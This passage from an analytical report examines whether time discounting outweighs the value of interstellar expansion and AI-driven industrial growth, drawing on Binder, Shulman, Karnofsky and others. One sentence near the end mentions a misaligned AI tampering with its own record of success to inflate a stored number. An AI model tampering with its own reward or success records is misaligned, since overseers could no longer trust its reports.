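The cubic formula also assumes that stars continue in every direction, but the Milky Way is a disc, and most of its stars near the Sun lie within roughly 1,000 light-years of its central plane. Once the settled sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars inside it grows only as t².

For a rough correction, treat the disc as an even slab that extends 1,000 light-years above and below the Sun. The fraction of the cubic total that remains is then

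1 − e^(−x)(1 + x/2), where x = 1,000ρ/s.

For ships travelling at light speed, the slab removes a negligible share of the value at a 1% discount rate, but 55% at 0.1%, leaving about 45 billion star-years. At a tenth of light speed, almost no value is lost even at 0.1%, because most of the stars that contribute to it are within a few hundred light-years.

The near edge of our galaxy's disc is about 25,000 light-years away, and the far edge is about 75,000. Apart from small satellite galaxies, the next destination is Andromeda, a comparable galaxy about 2.5 million light-years away. Fast ships can continue to billions of others. Over billions of years, however, the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than any ship can follow.

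The table shows the discount rate below which each stage supplies more than 1% of the total discounted value. It assumes that the disc is evenly dense and that Andromeda has as many stars as the Milky Way.

| Stage | Distance from the Sun (light-years) | Rate at light speed | Rate at 10% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars past the point where growth turns quadratic | 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
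| Stars past the disc's nearer rim | 25,000 | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 0.0002% | 0.00002% |
| Galaxies reached after a billion years, when cosmic expansion matters | a billion at light speed | 0.000001% | 0.000001% |

With the median philosopher's discount rate of 0.075% and expansion at light speed, the thickness of the galactic disc matters, but stars past its rim and other galaxies don't.

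A cruder calculation confirms this without any assumptions about geometry. Ord estimates that the affectable universe, his name for everything our actions could ever influence, holds between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Even if all 10^23 became available when the first light-speed ship could reach Andromeda, they would together be worth less than the Sun alone at any discount rate above about 0.002% a year.

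If the discount rate is zero or extremely close to it, the outer limits of reach matter most. Ord estimates that the affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years and contains about 20 billion galaxies. A ship that kept up a constant fraction of light speed would reach that fraction of the radius, so at 10% of light speed only a thousandth of the matter would be within reach. Below about 0.2% of light speed, ships might never escape the Milky Way's gravity.

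Armstrong and Sandberg estimate much smaller numbers, with 4.1 billion galaxies reachable by probes launched at 99% of light speed and 116 million at 50%. Part of the difference comes from their lower estimate of how many galaxies there are. The rest arises because their probes coast after launch and the expansion of space gradually slows them, which Ord says can cut the distance they reach by as much as half. A ship that speeds up again along the way avoids most of this loss.

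Even at light speed, reaching half of the reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years. A civilisation could get more computation from its energy by waiting after it arrived, because computing takes less energy in a colder universe. Ord calculates that after 500 billion years the same energy might run a trillion times as much computation, though he treats this as an upper bound that real hardware may never approach. A discount rate of one part in 10 billion a year would be enough to outweigh that gain.

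## Industrial growth before the solar system is fully used

Humanity now uses about one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's output. It can raise that share much faster than it can reach new stars, because factories can build more factories. While this growth lasts, resources rise by a constant percentage each year, a rate that expansion to other stars can't sustain for long.

Suppose that resources grow at rate g and that value is proportional to resources (the next section examines this assumption). Value t years from now is then e^(gt) times today's, and its discounted value is

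e^(gt) × e^(−ρt) = e^((g − ρ)t).

Until growth stops, each year adds more discounted value than the year before if the growth rate g exceeds the discount rate ρ, and less if ρ exceeds g. Goetz's claim that exponential discounting outweighs expansion depends on resources growing as a power of time, so it doesn't apply to this phase.

### The size of the ceiling

Growth around the Sun stops when collectors capture all of its light. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, independent researcher Carl Shulman estimates that about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of Earth's atmosphere. The Sun's total output is about 2 billion times as much, or about 4 × 10^26 watts.

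For present energy use, the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) gives a world supply of just over 600 exajoules in 2025, up 1.7% from 2024. That is an average of 1.9 × 10^13 watts, or 19 terawatts. Dividing the Sun's output by this average gives a ceiling, K, of about 2 × 10^13.

Other estimates of K differ by several times. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, estimates that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures, and solar power in space a billion times more than that. That makes K about 3 × 10^12, a seventh of the figure used here. The difference has little effect on when growth reaches the ceiling, because that date depends on the logarithm of K. At 3% growth, the lower ceiling comes only 63 years sooner.

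A factor of 2 × 10^13 is about 44 doublings. Shulman thinks solar panels might harvest 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth. That is 500 to 1,000 times present energy use, or nine or ten doublings. The other 34 or so doublings have to happen in space.

Waste heat forces growing industry to move off Earth. DSHR's Blog (2026) lists five successive limits that Nachtrieb and Smith identify, including the "Kelvin Limit", which applies even to a civilisation with unlimited fuel. All the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet has to radiate that heat into space to keep its temperature stable. Nuclear reactors and fossil fuels add heat beyond what sunlight brings. Shulman points out that with too many reactors, the oceans would eventually boil.

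### What the ceiling is worth

An economy growing at rate g reaches the ceiling after

T = ln K/g ≈ 30.6/g years.

From then on it has K times present resources every year, a stream worth K/ρ when it begins. Discounting it back to today multiplies it by e^(−ρT), which equals K^(−ρ/g), so the income after the ceiling is worth

W = K^(1 − ρ/g)/ρ years of present resource use.

In the same units, continuing the present world forever is worth 1/ρ, so the ratio of the two values is K^(1 − ρ/g). The ratio is 1 when the discount rate ρ equals the growth rate g. Because K is so large, the ratio is far above 1 when ρ is somewhat lower than g, and far below 1 when ρ is somewhat higher.

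With 3% growth and a 2% discount rate, resource use reaches the ceiling in about 1,020 years, when the discount factor has fallen to about one part in 740 million. Resource use is then 20 trillion times today's, so a year of it is still worth about 27,000 times as much as a year of present use after discounting. All the income after the ceiling is worth about 1.4 million years of present resource use, compared with 50 years for the present world continued forever.

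If the discount rate is 5% instead, the economy reaches the ceiling on the same date, but resource use at the ceiling is worth less than one second of present use. Growth before the ceiling still adds some value because it slows the fall in discounted value from 5% a year to 2%. The growing economy is worth 50 years of present use, compared with 20 for an unchanging one. But 86% of the growing economy's value arrives within the first century, and the solar system contributes almost nothing to it.

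Suppose industry doubles every year (g = ln 2 ≈ 0.69) and the discount rate is 10%, which is higher than almost anyone proposes for welfare. Industry then reaches the solar system's ceiling in 44 years, when the discount factor is 1.2%. Discounted to today, resource use after that point is worth about 2 × 10^12 years of present use, compared with ten years if use stayed at its present level forever.

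The table shows the value of the ceiling as a multiple of the value of the present world continued forever. At a growth rate of 32%, industry doubles about every two years.

| Discount rate | g = 2.4% (ceiling in 1,280 years) | g = 3% (1,020 years) | g = 32% (96 years) | g = 69% (44 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 × 10^10 | 1 × 10^11 | 1 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 1% | 6 × 10^7 | 7 × 10^8 | 8 × 10^12 | 1 × 10^13 |
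| 2% | 160 | 27,000 | 3 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^12 |
| 5% | 4 × 10^−15 | 1 × 10^−9 | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^12 |
| 10% | 8 × 10^−43 | 9 × 10^−32 | 1 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^11 |

These figures leave out value produced before the economy reaches the ceiling. If the economy yields value in proportion to its size throughout, income after the ceiling makes up about 1 − ρ/g of the total. That is a third at 3% growth and a 2% discount rate, and 86% with yearly doubling and a 10% discount rate. However, output reinvested in growth, such as steel for a new factory, doesn't improve anyone's life at the time. An agent whose values are proportional to resources would do best to reinvest everything until growth stopped, as long as g exceeds ρ, so all the value would come from income after the ceiling.

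With industrial growth, the value that comes after the first 1,000 years may not be negligible, and even when it is, the ceiling can be worth far more than the present world. At a 2% discount rate, a settled sphere that starts expanding today has only three parts in a million of its value after the first 1,000 years. An economy growing at 3% towards the ceiling has about 46% of its value after that point, even if it yields value as it grows. With yearly doubling and a 10% discount rate, almost none of the value comes after 1,000 years, yet the ceiling is worth 240 billion times as much as the present world.

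Real growth won't keep to one rate, but at a given discount rate ρ, the present value of the ceiling depends only on when growth reaches it. The ceiling outweighs the present world if growth reaches it within ln K/ρ, or 30.6/ρ, years, where K is the ratio of the ceiling's undiscounted value to the present world's. This limit is about 3,060 years at a 1% discount rate, 1,530 at 2%, 610 at 5% and 306 at 10%.

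### Growth with human workers

According to the Energy Institute, world energy demand has grown sixfold over the past 75 years and the world economy 14-fold, or an average of 2.4% and 3.5% a year. The ceiling is a limit on energy, so the growth rate of energy demand is the better guide. At 2.4% a year, demand would reach the ceiling in about 1,280 years. At last year's rate of 1.7%, it would take about 1,800 years.

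An agent with the median economist's pure time preference of 0.5%, or even the mean of 1.1%, therefore cares a great deal about the Sun without an industrial revolution, as long as ordinary growth lasts for more than a thousand years. That is a strong assumption, since growth of a few percent a year began only a couple of centuries ago. At discount rates above 2.4%, the ceiling matters only if industry grows faster than it has on average since the 1950s.

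### Growth without human workers

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, explains why growth is slow now and might speed up once there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. An economy today gains little by building extra factories, because it has no workers to staff them. It therefore consumes about four-fifths of its output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If machines could do the work, the economy could build workers as well as factories, and its growth would depend on how quickly the whole stock of machines could copy itself.

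A single-industry example shows how to calculate that speed. Suppose that equipment worth 100 turns out goods worth 100 a year, of which 40 go on materials and repairs. The other 60 can become new equipment, so the economy can grow by 60% a year. Real industries need different mixes of one another's products, and the American government publishes tables of what each industry buys from every other. If x is the list of every industry's output, and A, D and B record the materials, the wear and the equipment that each unit of output requires, balanced growth at rate g means

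x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

The fastest growth rate the economy can sustain is the largest g that solves this with positive output in every industry. John von Neumann developed the method, and Binder applies it to American data for about 400 industries.

The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, adds costs and delays one at a time. Binder replaces human labour with computing power and robot bodies at $30,000 each, doubles the equipment that mines need, and adds a delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Delays matter more at higher growth rates. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, equipment tied up in a two-year project could otherwise have more than doubled.

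If the economy reinvests all its output, the growth rate g is 0.59 a year with factories at wartime levels of use, so the doubling time is 1.2 years and the ceiling is 52 years away. With factories running every hour of the week, g is 0.95, the doubling time is nine months, and the ceiling is 32 years away. If people consume part of the output, Binder's illustrative rates fall to 0.32 and 0.57, which put the ceiling 96 or 54 years away. The calculation assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to automate labour.

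Impatience also slows growth. For a planner who balances consumption now against growth, the best growth rate is (g − ρ)/η, where g is the maximum rate and η is the same measure as in the Ramsey rule. With η at 1 and a discount rate ρ of 10%, the planner would choose a growth rate of 0.49 instead of 0.59 and reach the ceiling after about 63 years instead of 52. Binder doubts that any single planner will decide this. If two countries start equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the second's output after two years.

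Today's economy can't switch to maximum growth at once because, as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* explains, it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and raw metal. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first. Electricity supply would double in about four years, then again in another two. Later growth could be faster than his estimates, since American factories suit human workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates a higher rate by leaving out buildings and services that exist only for people and by using cheaper, shorter-lived equipment.

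### Doubling every few months

Shulman expects much faster growth. He points out that fruit flies, which have bodies and nervous systems, can multiply a hundredfold within weeks, so physics allows complicated machinery to copy itself that quickly. He estimates that a $30,000 AI chip with roughly the computing power of a human brain would earn back its price in 300 hours if its software could do work worth $100 an hour. Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and one with good enough control could replace several workers. The best solar panels already return the energy used to make them in under a year.

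Shulman admits that these payback times leave out the cost of building the factories quickly. The chipmaker TSMC had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment, so recovering the cost of that plant and equipment within a year would require much higher prices. He still thinks that another tenfold improvement in solar technology, comparable to past gains, could cut the doubling time for energy to about a month. In the interview, he said a transition of this general kind would more likely than not begin within 20 years.

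Forethought's researchers take a similar view. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year once it matched human research effort, enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. It argues that explosive industrial expansion would probably follow. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for weekly doubling. They expect three phases: AI directing human workers, then machines that copy themselves, then manufacturing with atomic precision.

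| Source of the growth rate | Doubling time | Years to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| World energy use in 2025 (Energy Institute) | 41 years | 1,800 |
| World energy use, 75-year average (Energy Institute) | 29 years | 1,280 |
| Automated economy with consumption (*Part 1*) | 1.2 to 2.2 years | 54 to 96 |
| Automated economy, all output reinvested (*Part 1*) | 9 months to 1.2 years | 32 to 52 |
| Shulman's figure for energy | 1 month | 3.7 |
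| Weekly doubling (Forethought) | 1 week | 0.8 |

The two fastest rows are better read as the speed of an early burst of growth than as forecasts of when the Sun will be fully used, since even Armstrong and Sandberg's optimistic schedule has Mercury's disassembly alone taking 31 years.

Monthly doubling would matter even to very impatient agents. A reinforcement learner with γ = 0.99 and daily steps discounts at about 370% a year, far above Binder's growth rates but below the roughly 830% a year of monthly doubling. If growth began today, an agent that really discounted at 370% would value the ceiling at about 27 million times the present world, but a delay of less than five years would cancel that advantage.

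### Tasks that machines can't do

The estimates of yearly doubling or faster assume that machines can do all the work. Economists who doubt explosive growth mostly dispute that assumption. In a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) study how "weak links" limit explosive growth. When output requires many tasks together, automating most of them makes those tasks cheap, but the remaining ones still limit output.

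Binder replies that a few such tasks would matter less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. By then, he expects, someone will have automated the rest. But a 20-fold rise is only 4.3 of the 44 doublings. If the last task could never be automated, growth would end at around 20 times present output (or continue at the pace of the human population), and the prize would be at most 20 present worlds. The argument for a large K under fast growth therefore depends on automation becoming complete soon enough.

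Robots are the most visible shortage. *How fast could robot production scale up*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average. Output of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but only about 16,000 were made in 2025. The supply of precision gearboxes currently limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output. Production would reach that limit in two and a half years on the current trend, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise it. Binder's transition requires tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI.

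Readers of Binder's *Part 1* suggested that computer chips could be another bottleneck, because the most advanced ones depend on slow, complicated supply chains. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could make up for long lead times by building more chip plants. He admitted that he hadn't looked into the question in detail, and that one of his broad industry categories could contain a hidden bottleneck.

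### Materials, heat and law

Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so even large increases in its cost do little to slow growth. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of it. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double closer to every two years than every year.

Mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that it would fall to about 0.15% if the economy were ten times its present size. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms are locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder doesn't expect this to stop growth, because aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. But a tenfold increase is a little over three doublings. The materials for the other 40 doublings would have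 to come from common rock or from other planets and asteroids, and the input-output tables contain no data on either kind of mining.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (technosphere.blog, 2025) argues that rapidly tightening thermodynamic constraints rule out explosive growth, and that better efficiency leads to more use and so to more waste heat. This holds for Earth in the long run. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach Earth's limit of about 1,000 times the present level in ten years. Growth confined to Earth would be worth far less than growth that continued until the solar system was fully used. With 3% growth and a 2% discount rate, a ceiling of 1,000 is worth ten present worlds instead of 27,000. With yearly doubling and a 10% discount rate, it is worth about 370. Earth's limit doesn't apply to industry that moves off the planet, where there is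 far more room to radiate heat.

Regulation could also slow growth, as Binder expects, but he thinks it couldn't stop an automated economy, because one could be built almost anywhere and would make its hosts enormously rich. Shulman thinks the United Arab Emirates, for example, would allow construction that raised its income a hundredfold even if the United States did not. The leading powers could prevent this by agreeing to block such projects everywhere, which Binder regards as very hard but not impossible.

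A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The objection is fair, since Binder takes full automation as given and calculates what a fully automated economy could do. But for a discounter, halving the probability halves the expected value once, while at a 10% discount rate every additional seven years of delay halves it again.

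But even a long delay leaves much of the value. Suppose AGI arrives in 2050, the transition takes ten years, and growth then proceeds at 0.32 a year, the slowest of Binder's rates with consumption. The ceiling comes about 130 years from now. At a 10% discount rate, it is worth about 45 million times as much as the present world, and a century-long worldwide ban cuts that to about 2,000 times. At a 20% discount rate, the ceiling is worth about 100 times as much as the present world if there is no ban, and practically nothing if there is one.

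### Why exponential growth must end

Growth at any constant rate eventually exceeds what a fixed stock of resources can support. In *This Can't Go On*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky calculates that 2% annual growth for another 8,200 years would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Yearly doubling would reach the same limit within about 250 years, and monthly doubling within 20.

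These are outer limits because they concern atoms rather than energy. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would reach the Sun's whole output within 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. The formula for T gives a similar figure for the Sun, about 1,350 years. Some readers objected that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more resources, and Karnofsky replied in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Their objection concerns how value relates to resources, so it doesn't change the limit on energy use.

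Karnofsky thinks today's growth could give way to stagnation, explosive growth that quickly reaches the limits, or collapse. He doesn't think gradual stagnation is the most likely. For an agent with a 2% discount rate, the ceiling is worth about 8 trillion present worlds if the economy doubles every year and 27,000 if it grows steadily at 3%, while an economy that stagnates tomorrow is worth one present world.

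How growth changes at the solar system's resource ceiling depends on how fast the economy was growing before. An economy that doubles every year would need a second Sun one year after using up the first, but light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star. Its growth would drop almost at once from a continuously compounded 69% a year to whatever the first ships could supply. After that, its resources would grow roughly with the cube of time as the settled sphere expanded.

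Slower growth can continue for a while after the Sun is fully used. An economy growing at 3% a year would need a second Sun after 23 years and about 20 Suns after a century. By then, ships launched at close to light speed when the Sun came into full use would have reached thousands of stars, more than industry could use. Growth at 3% could last until about 480 years after launch, when roughly 1.9 million stars would be in use. The speed of light would then limit growth, which would drop abruptly from 3% to about 0.6% a year and keep falling as 3/t, where t is the number of years since launch. Ships launched at the same time but travelling at a tenth of light speed could never keep up with 3% growth, so avoiding the slowdown would require launching them centuries before the stars were needed.

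## Whether value grows in step with resources

This report has so far assumed that doubling the energy, or the number of stars, doubles the value. An agent that cares about welfare needs a reason to accept this, and the usual reason is that more resources can support more lives. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, starts from the claim that being born in 1960 or in 2960 makes no difference to the moral value of a person's well-being, so more may be at stake in periods when more people live. A discounter rejects the claim that birth dates make no difference, but can still accept that more may be at stake when more people live. If each life needs a fixed amount of energy and adds a fixed amount of welfare, and value is the sum of everyone's welfare (the total utilitarian view), then value rises in proportion to energy.

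The value of a star depends on how many people it can support. Humanity now uses about 2.3 kilowatts per person, and at that rate the Sun could supply about 1.6 × 10^23 people, making it worth about 2 × 10^13 times as much as the present world. Bostrom's cautious estimate is only ten billion people per star, which would make a fully used Sun worth only about 1.2 times as much as the present world. Nearly all the extra value would then have to come from other stars. With ships at a tenth of light speed and a 1% annual discount rate, those stars would be worth about 120 times as much as the present world if settlement began today, but a delay of about 480 years would reduce their value to that of the present world.

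### Diminishing returns

If the population stays the same, extra resources make each person richer, and the Ramsey rule's η measures how quickly the benefit of an extra pound falls as they do. If value is proportional to resources^(1−η), then at η = 0 it grows in proportion to resources. At η = 0.5 it grows as their square root, so quadrupling resources doubles value.

During interstellar expansion, resources that grow as t³ yield value that grows as t^(3(1−η)), or t^1.5 when η is 0.5. At a discount rate of 1%, an expansion that matches the present world after ten years is worth 6,000 times the present world if value is proportional to resources, but only about 42 times if η is 0.5. The share of its value that arrives after the first 1,000 years falls from 1% to about 0.12%.

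During industrial growth, resources grow as e^(gt) and value as e^(g(1−η)t). Discounted value therefore rises from year to year only if

ρ < g(1 − η),

so the threshold falls from g to g(1 − η). The income after the ceiling is worth K^(1−η−ρ/g) times the present world continued forever.

With 3% growth and η = 0.5, the threshold discount rate is 1.5%. The square root of K is only about 4.5 million, so at a 2% discount rate, a year at the ceiling is worth 0.006 of a present year instead of 27,000. The growing economy is still worth about 200 present years, compared with 50 for an unchanging one, but less than 0.2% of that value comes from the period after the ceiling.

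At η = 1, value is the logarithm of resources. Multiplying resources by K then adds ln K, or about 31 units, where one unit is the gain from having 2.7 times as much. Suppose that the average person now has 20 times the resources at which a life would have zero value. Value per person is then 3 units today and would be about 34 if the Sun were fully used, which is 11 times as much before discounting. Earth alone would provide 7 of the 31 extra units, because its limit is about 1,000 times present energy use.

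The table shows what the ceiling is worth as a multiple of the present world continued forever.

| Discount rate | Square root (η = 0.5), g = 3% | Square root, g = 69% | Logarithm (η = 1), g = 3% | Logarithm, g = 69% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27,000 | 4 million | 0.07 | 9 |
| 1% | 165 | 3 million | 0.0004 | 7 |
| 2% | 0.006 | 2 million | 2 × 10^−8 | 5 |
| 5% | 3 × 10^−16 | 490,000 | 8 × 10^−22 | 1.2 |

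If value is logarithmic in resources, the solar system is worth at most about 11 times as much as the present world, even if resource use doubles every year. At ordinary growth rates, a 0.5% discount rate is enough to make its value minor. Other stars add even less. With expansion at light speed and a 1% discount rate, they are worth about 100,000 Suns if value is proportional to resources, but if value is logarithmic, they raise the value of a fully used Sun by only about a quarter.

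When η is greater than 1, this kind of function has an upper limit. At η = 2, doubling a person's resources adds half the welfare that unlimited resources would add.

### More people or richer people

These results depend on a fixed population. The η in the Ramsey rule describes what an extra pound does for one person, and a total utilitarian can avoid diminishing returns by adding people instead of making them richer. Let c₀ be the resources at which a life is worth nothing, and let someone with resources c have welfare ln(c/c₀). If N people share resources R equally, total welfare is

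N ln(R/(N c₀)).

Total welfare is largest when each person has e × c₀, about 2.7 times the break-even amount c₀. It then equals R/(e c₀), which is proportional to total resources R. So total welfare can grow in step with resources even if each person's welfare is logarithmic in their share.

On the figures above, the best population for a total utilitarian is 7.4 times as large as today's for the same resources, but each person has a third of the welfare. Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" is the claim that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones, and many people reject total utilitarianism because it implies this. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that extinction is bad on a wide range of moral views, but making the future very large is especially valuable only on views close to total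 utilitarianism.

People also can't multiply as fast as factories. A population that doubles every 30 years grows by 2.3% a year and would need about 1,300 years to reach 2 × 10^13 times its present size. For a total utilitarian who counts only human lives, the threshold discount rate is therefore close to 2.3%, however fast industry grows. Minds running on computers could multiply as fast as the machines that hold them. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post on the limits to growth, one participant thought that virtual reality and digital minds made diminishing returns from matter to well-being much less certain. For someone with a 5% discount rate, whether Binder's growth rates matter therefore depends largely on whether such minds would have any welfare.

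On the average view, value depends on welfare per person, so adding people at the same level of welfare adds nothing. If the agent averages over the people alive each year and sums those averages over time, resources matter only through individual wealth, and the figures for a fixed population apply. If the agent instead averages over everyone who ever lives, the 10^23 people in Bostrom's supercluster would outnumber everyone before them so heavily that their quality of life would determine the average. Without discounting, this makes the far future very important but gives almost no reason to make it larger. With discounting, the agent weights each life by its discount factor, so the supercluster's people dominate the average only at discount rates low enough that they would also supply most of a discounted total.

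### Bounded value

If value grows in proportion to resources, an agent should accept a 99% chance of extinction for a 1% chance of a world slightly more than 100 times as good. Many people take this as evidence that value approaches an upper limit. Anyone persuaded by such examples will probably put the limit low by cosmic standards, since a flourishing solar system already seems to provide most of what people ordinarily want from the future.

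Even if value has a low upper limit, that limit can be well above the value of the present world. Suppose the best possible world is 100 times as good as ours and needs 1,000 times our resources, which Earth could roughly supply. At 3% growth, the economy gets there in 230 years. Discounted to today, living in the best world from then on is worth about ten times as much as living in the present world forever if the discount rate is 1%, about the same if it is 2%, and about a thousandth as much if it is 5%. If the economy doubles every year instead, it gets there in ten years, and the best world is worth about 60 times as much as the present one even at a 5% discount rate. So an impatient agent with bounded values could still care a great deal about the next few decades of industrial growth, but it would have no reason to care about the Sun's remaining output or about other stars.

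Having enough resources to reach a limit on value doesn't guarantee reaching it, because people might use them badly. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* considers whether an upper bound on moral value would make likely futures either extremely good or almost worthless, so that preventing existential catastrophe would be the only thing worth working on. It finds that the bound doesn't adequately support that conclusion.

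In the discussion of *Against Discount Rates*, a LessWrong post, one participant warned that people with unbounded values should never build an AI with bounded ones, because this could do "infinite damage". Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, give a reason to think the damage would be finite. They argue that, unless current physics is badly wrong, any decision can affect only a finite region for a finite time, matter there has a finite number of possible arrangements, and a physical mind can rank only a finite number of them. This holds even for someone who would never trade a human life for any number of bananas. A galaxy holds a finite number of bananas, so a large enough finite number can represent the life's greater value. But this maximum may still be astronomically large, so the argument does not support a bound near the scale of the solar system.

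### More welfare from each unit of energy

Better technology might produce more welfare from the same energy. If welfare per unit of energy grows by h a year while energy use grows by g, value grows by g + h, and so does the threshold rate, until efficiency stops improving. If efficiency has risen by a factor of E by the time the economy reaches the ceiling, the ceiling is worth E times as much as before, and the rate at which it only matches the present world becomes

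ρ = g(1 + ln E/ln K).

For people with bodies, E can't be very large. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so even a civilisation that spent energy on nothing but food, with no losses, would support only about 23 times as many people per watt as the world does now. Bostrom's figures for simulated minds imply about 10^25 per star, or 60 times the number of people the Sun could supply at present rates of use. A 60-fold gain raises the threshold from 3% to 3.4%. (Bostrom's figure for the brain is an upper one, so the gain could be thousands of times larger.)

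The known physical limits are much higher. Sandberg and Manheim cite a quantum bound of 6 × 10^33 operations a second for each joule of energy in a computer. At Bostrom's figure for the brain, one joule could support about 6 × 10^16 minds. No real machine would come close, because correcting errors uses energy, but nobody knows how much of the gap engineers could close. A 10^30-fold gain would raise the threshold at 3% growth to nearly 10%. Each tenfold gain in efficiency offsets 230 years of delay at a 1% discount rate and 46 years at 5%.

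The debate over efficiency on Earth has mostly been about monetary output. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, argue that energy and heat limit the size of the world economy even after it stops emitting carbon. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, answer that people have repeatedly replaced scarce resources with more plentiful ones. They think growth might continue for thousands of years, though they stress that such projections are very uncertain. A thousand years of growth at 2% would multiply output by almost 500 million. If energy use were limited to 1,000 times today's, each unit of energy would have to produce about 500,000 times as much output as it does now. Substitution may raise monetary output that much, but a matching rise in welfare seems less plausible.

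Goetz dismissed the idea that minds might get better at turning resources into utility, because the improvement would "run up against the Planck limit pretty soon". He is right that efficiency can't grow exponentially forever. Sandberg and Manheim test the point with deliberately absurd assumptions. They suppose that the mass of the Milky Way is turned into 4 × 10^40 humans, who each produce a googol (10^100) dollars of value every year for 100,000 years. Compared with the present value of everything humanity produces, this amounts to a return of only 0.3% a year. Over the same period, a 1% discount rate reduces value by a factor of 10^434.

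But a limit that arrives soon gives a discounter more reason to care about efficiency, because a large early gain loses little of its value to discounting. Goetz's dismissal shows only that efficiency can't offset the discounting of the distant future.

Sandberg and Manheim describe an exception to the usual argument, an agent that values the size of a number stored in a computer. Each extra bit of memory doubles the largest number the computer can store, so this value would grow exponentially with resources. Within 100,000 years, the space that humanity could reach might in theory hold 10^134 bits, enough for a number with 3 × 10^133 digits. For as long as the expansion lasted, such value would grow faster than any constant discount rate could reduce it, since one extra bit makes up for 69 years of delay at 1%. Sandberg and Manheim doubt that anything except a misaligned AI, tampering with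 its own record of success, would value this. Even so, the claim that discounting outweighs expansion depends on value growing no faster than some power of resources, as well as on a limit to the speed of travel.

### Whose clock counts

Goetz considered minds that run 100 times faster, for which a discount could count either calendar years or experienced years. For minds at Y times normal speed, a rate of ρ per experienced year becomes Yρ per calendar year, so at Y = 100, a rate of 1% becomes 100%. Goetz made this adjustment but did not account for the 100 years of experience that each calendar year would then contain.

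In an unchanging world, the two effects cancel. The yearly flow of value is Y times larger, but the discount rate per calendar year is also Y times higher, so the sum over time is still Y/(Yρ) = 1/ρ, or 100 experienced years at a 1% rate. With Y = 100, those years come sooner, on average one calendar year from now instead of 100.

The two effects don't cancel in a growing world, because ships don't travel faster when minds do. The discounted value of a steadily expanding sphere becomes

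Y × 6c/(Yρ)⁴ = 6c/(Y³ρ⁴),

which is a millionth of its former value when Y is 100. Goetz's own disc grows as t² and loses a factor of only 10,000. At his rate, its value falls from 720,000 star-years to 72, where a single star is still worth about 14. His version, without the extra experience, would give 0.72 and 0.14. Expansion multiplies value by five in both versions, because the extra experience increases the value of every date equally. For the same reason, it doesn't change the tiny share that he calculated for the years after the first decade.

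Faster thinking also makes it harder for industrial growth to outpace discounting. If minds run Y times faster, the threshold becomes ρ < g/Y, so with yearly doubling and Y = 100 the discount rate would have to be below 0.69% per experienced year. At 1%, the ceiling is worth about a millionth of the present world's value, compared with ten trillion times that value at ordinary speed. The original threshold would apply again if fast minds could also make factories copy themselves 100 times faster. However, Binder's rates depend mainly on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment, and faster thinking wouldn't speed up that production nearly as much.

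Fast minds also need more power. If a thought takes the same energy at any speed, the power that runs one mind at 100 times normal speed could run 100 minds at normal speed, and both would produce the same amount of experience each calendar year. An agent that discounts by experienced time does better with the 100 slower minds, and better still with 10,000 minds at a hundredth of normal speed. At that speed, a discount rate of 1% per experienced year is only 0.01% per calendar year, and total experience is unchanged.

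### Shulman's two replies

Carl Shulman took this reasoning further in a comment on *Rationalists don't care about the future*. An agent that discounts by its own experienced time could stop experiencing time, for example by going into digital storage or having itself frozen, while probes or the rest of society settled the stars. It would wake when they had finished. In Goetz's galaxy, light-speed settlers reach the rim after 50,000 years. The agent would then wake to 100 billion undiscounted stars, worth about 1.4 trillion star-years, or two million times the total that Goetz calculated. Subjective discounting would therefore make the agent extremely patient about space, whereas Goetz had expected it to be indifferent.

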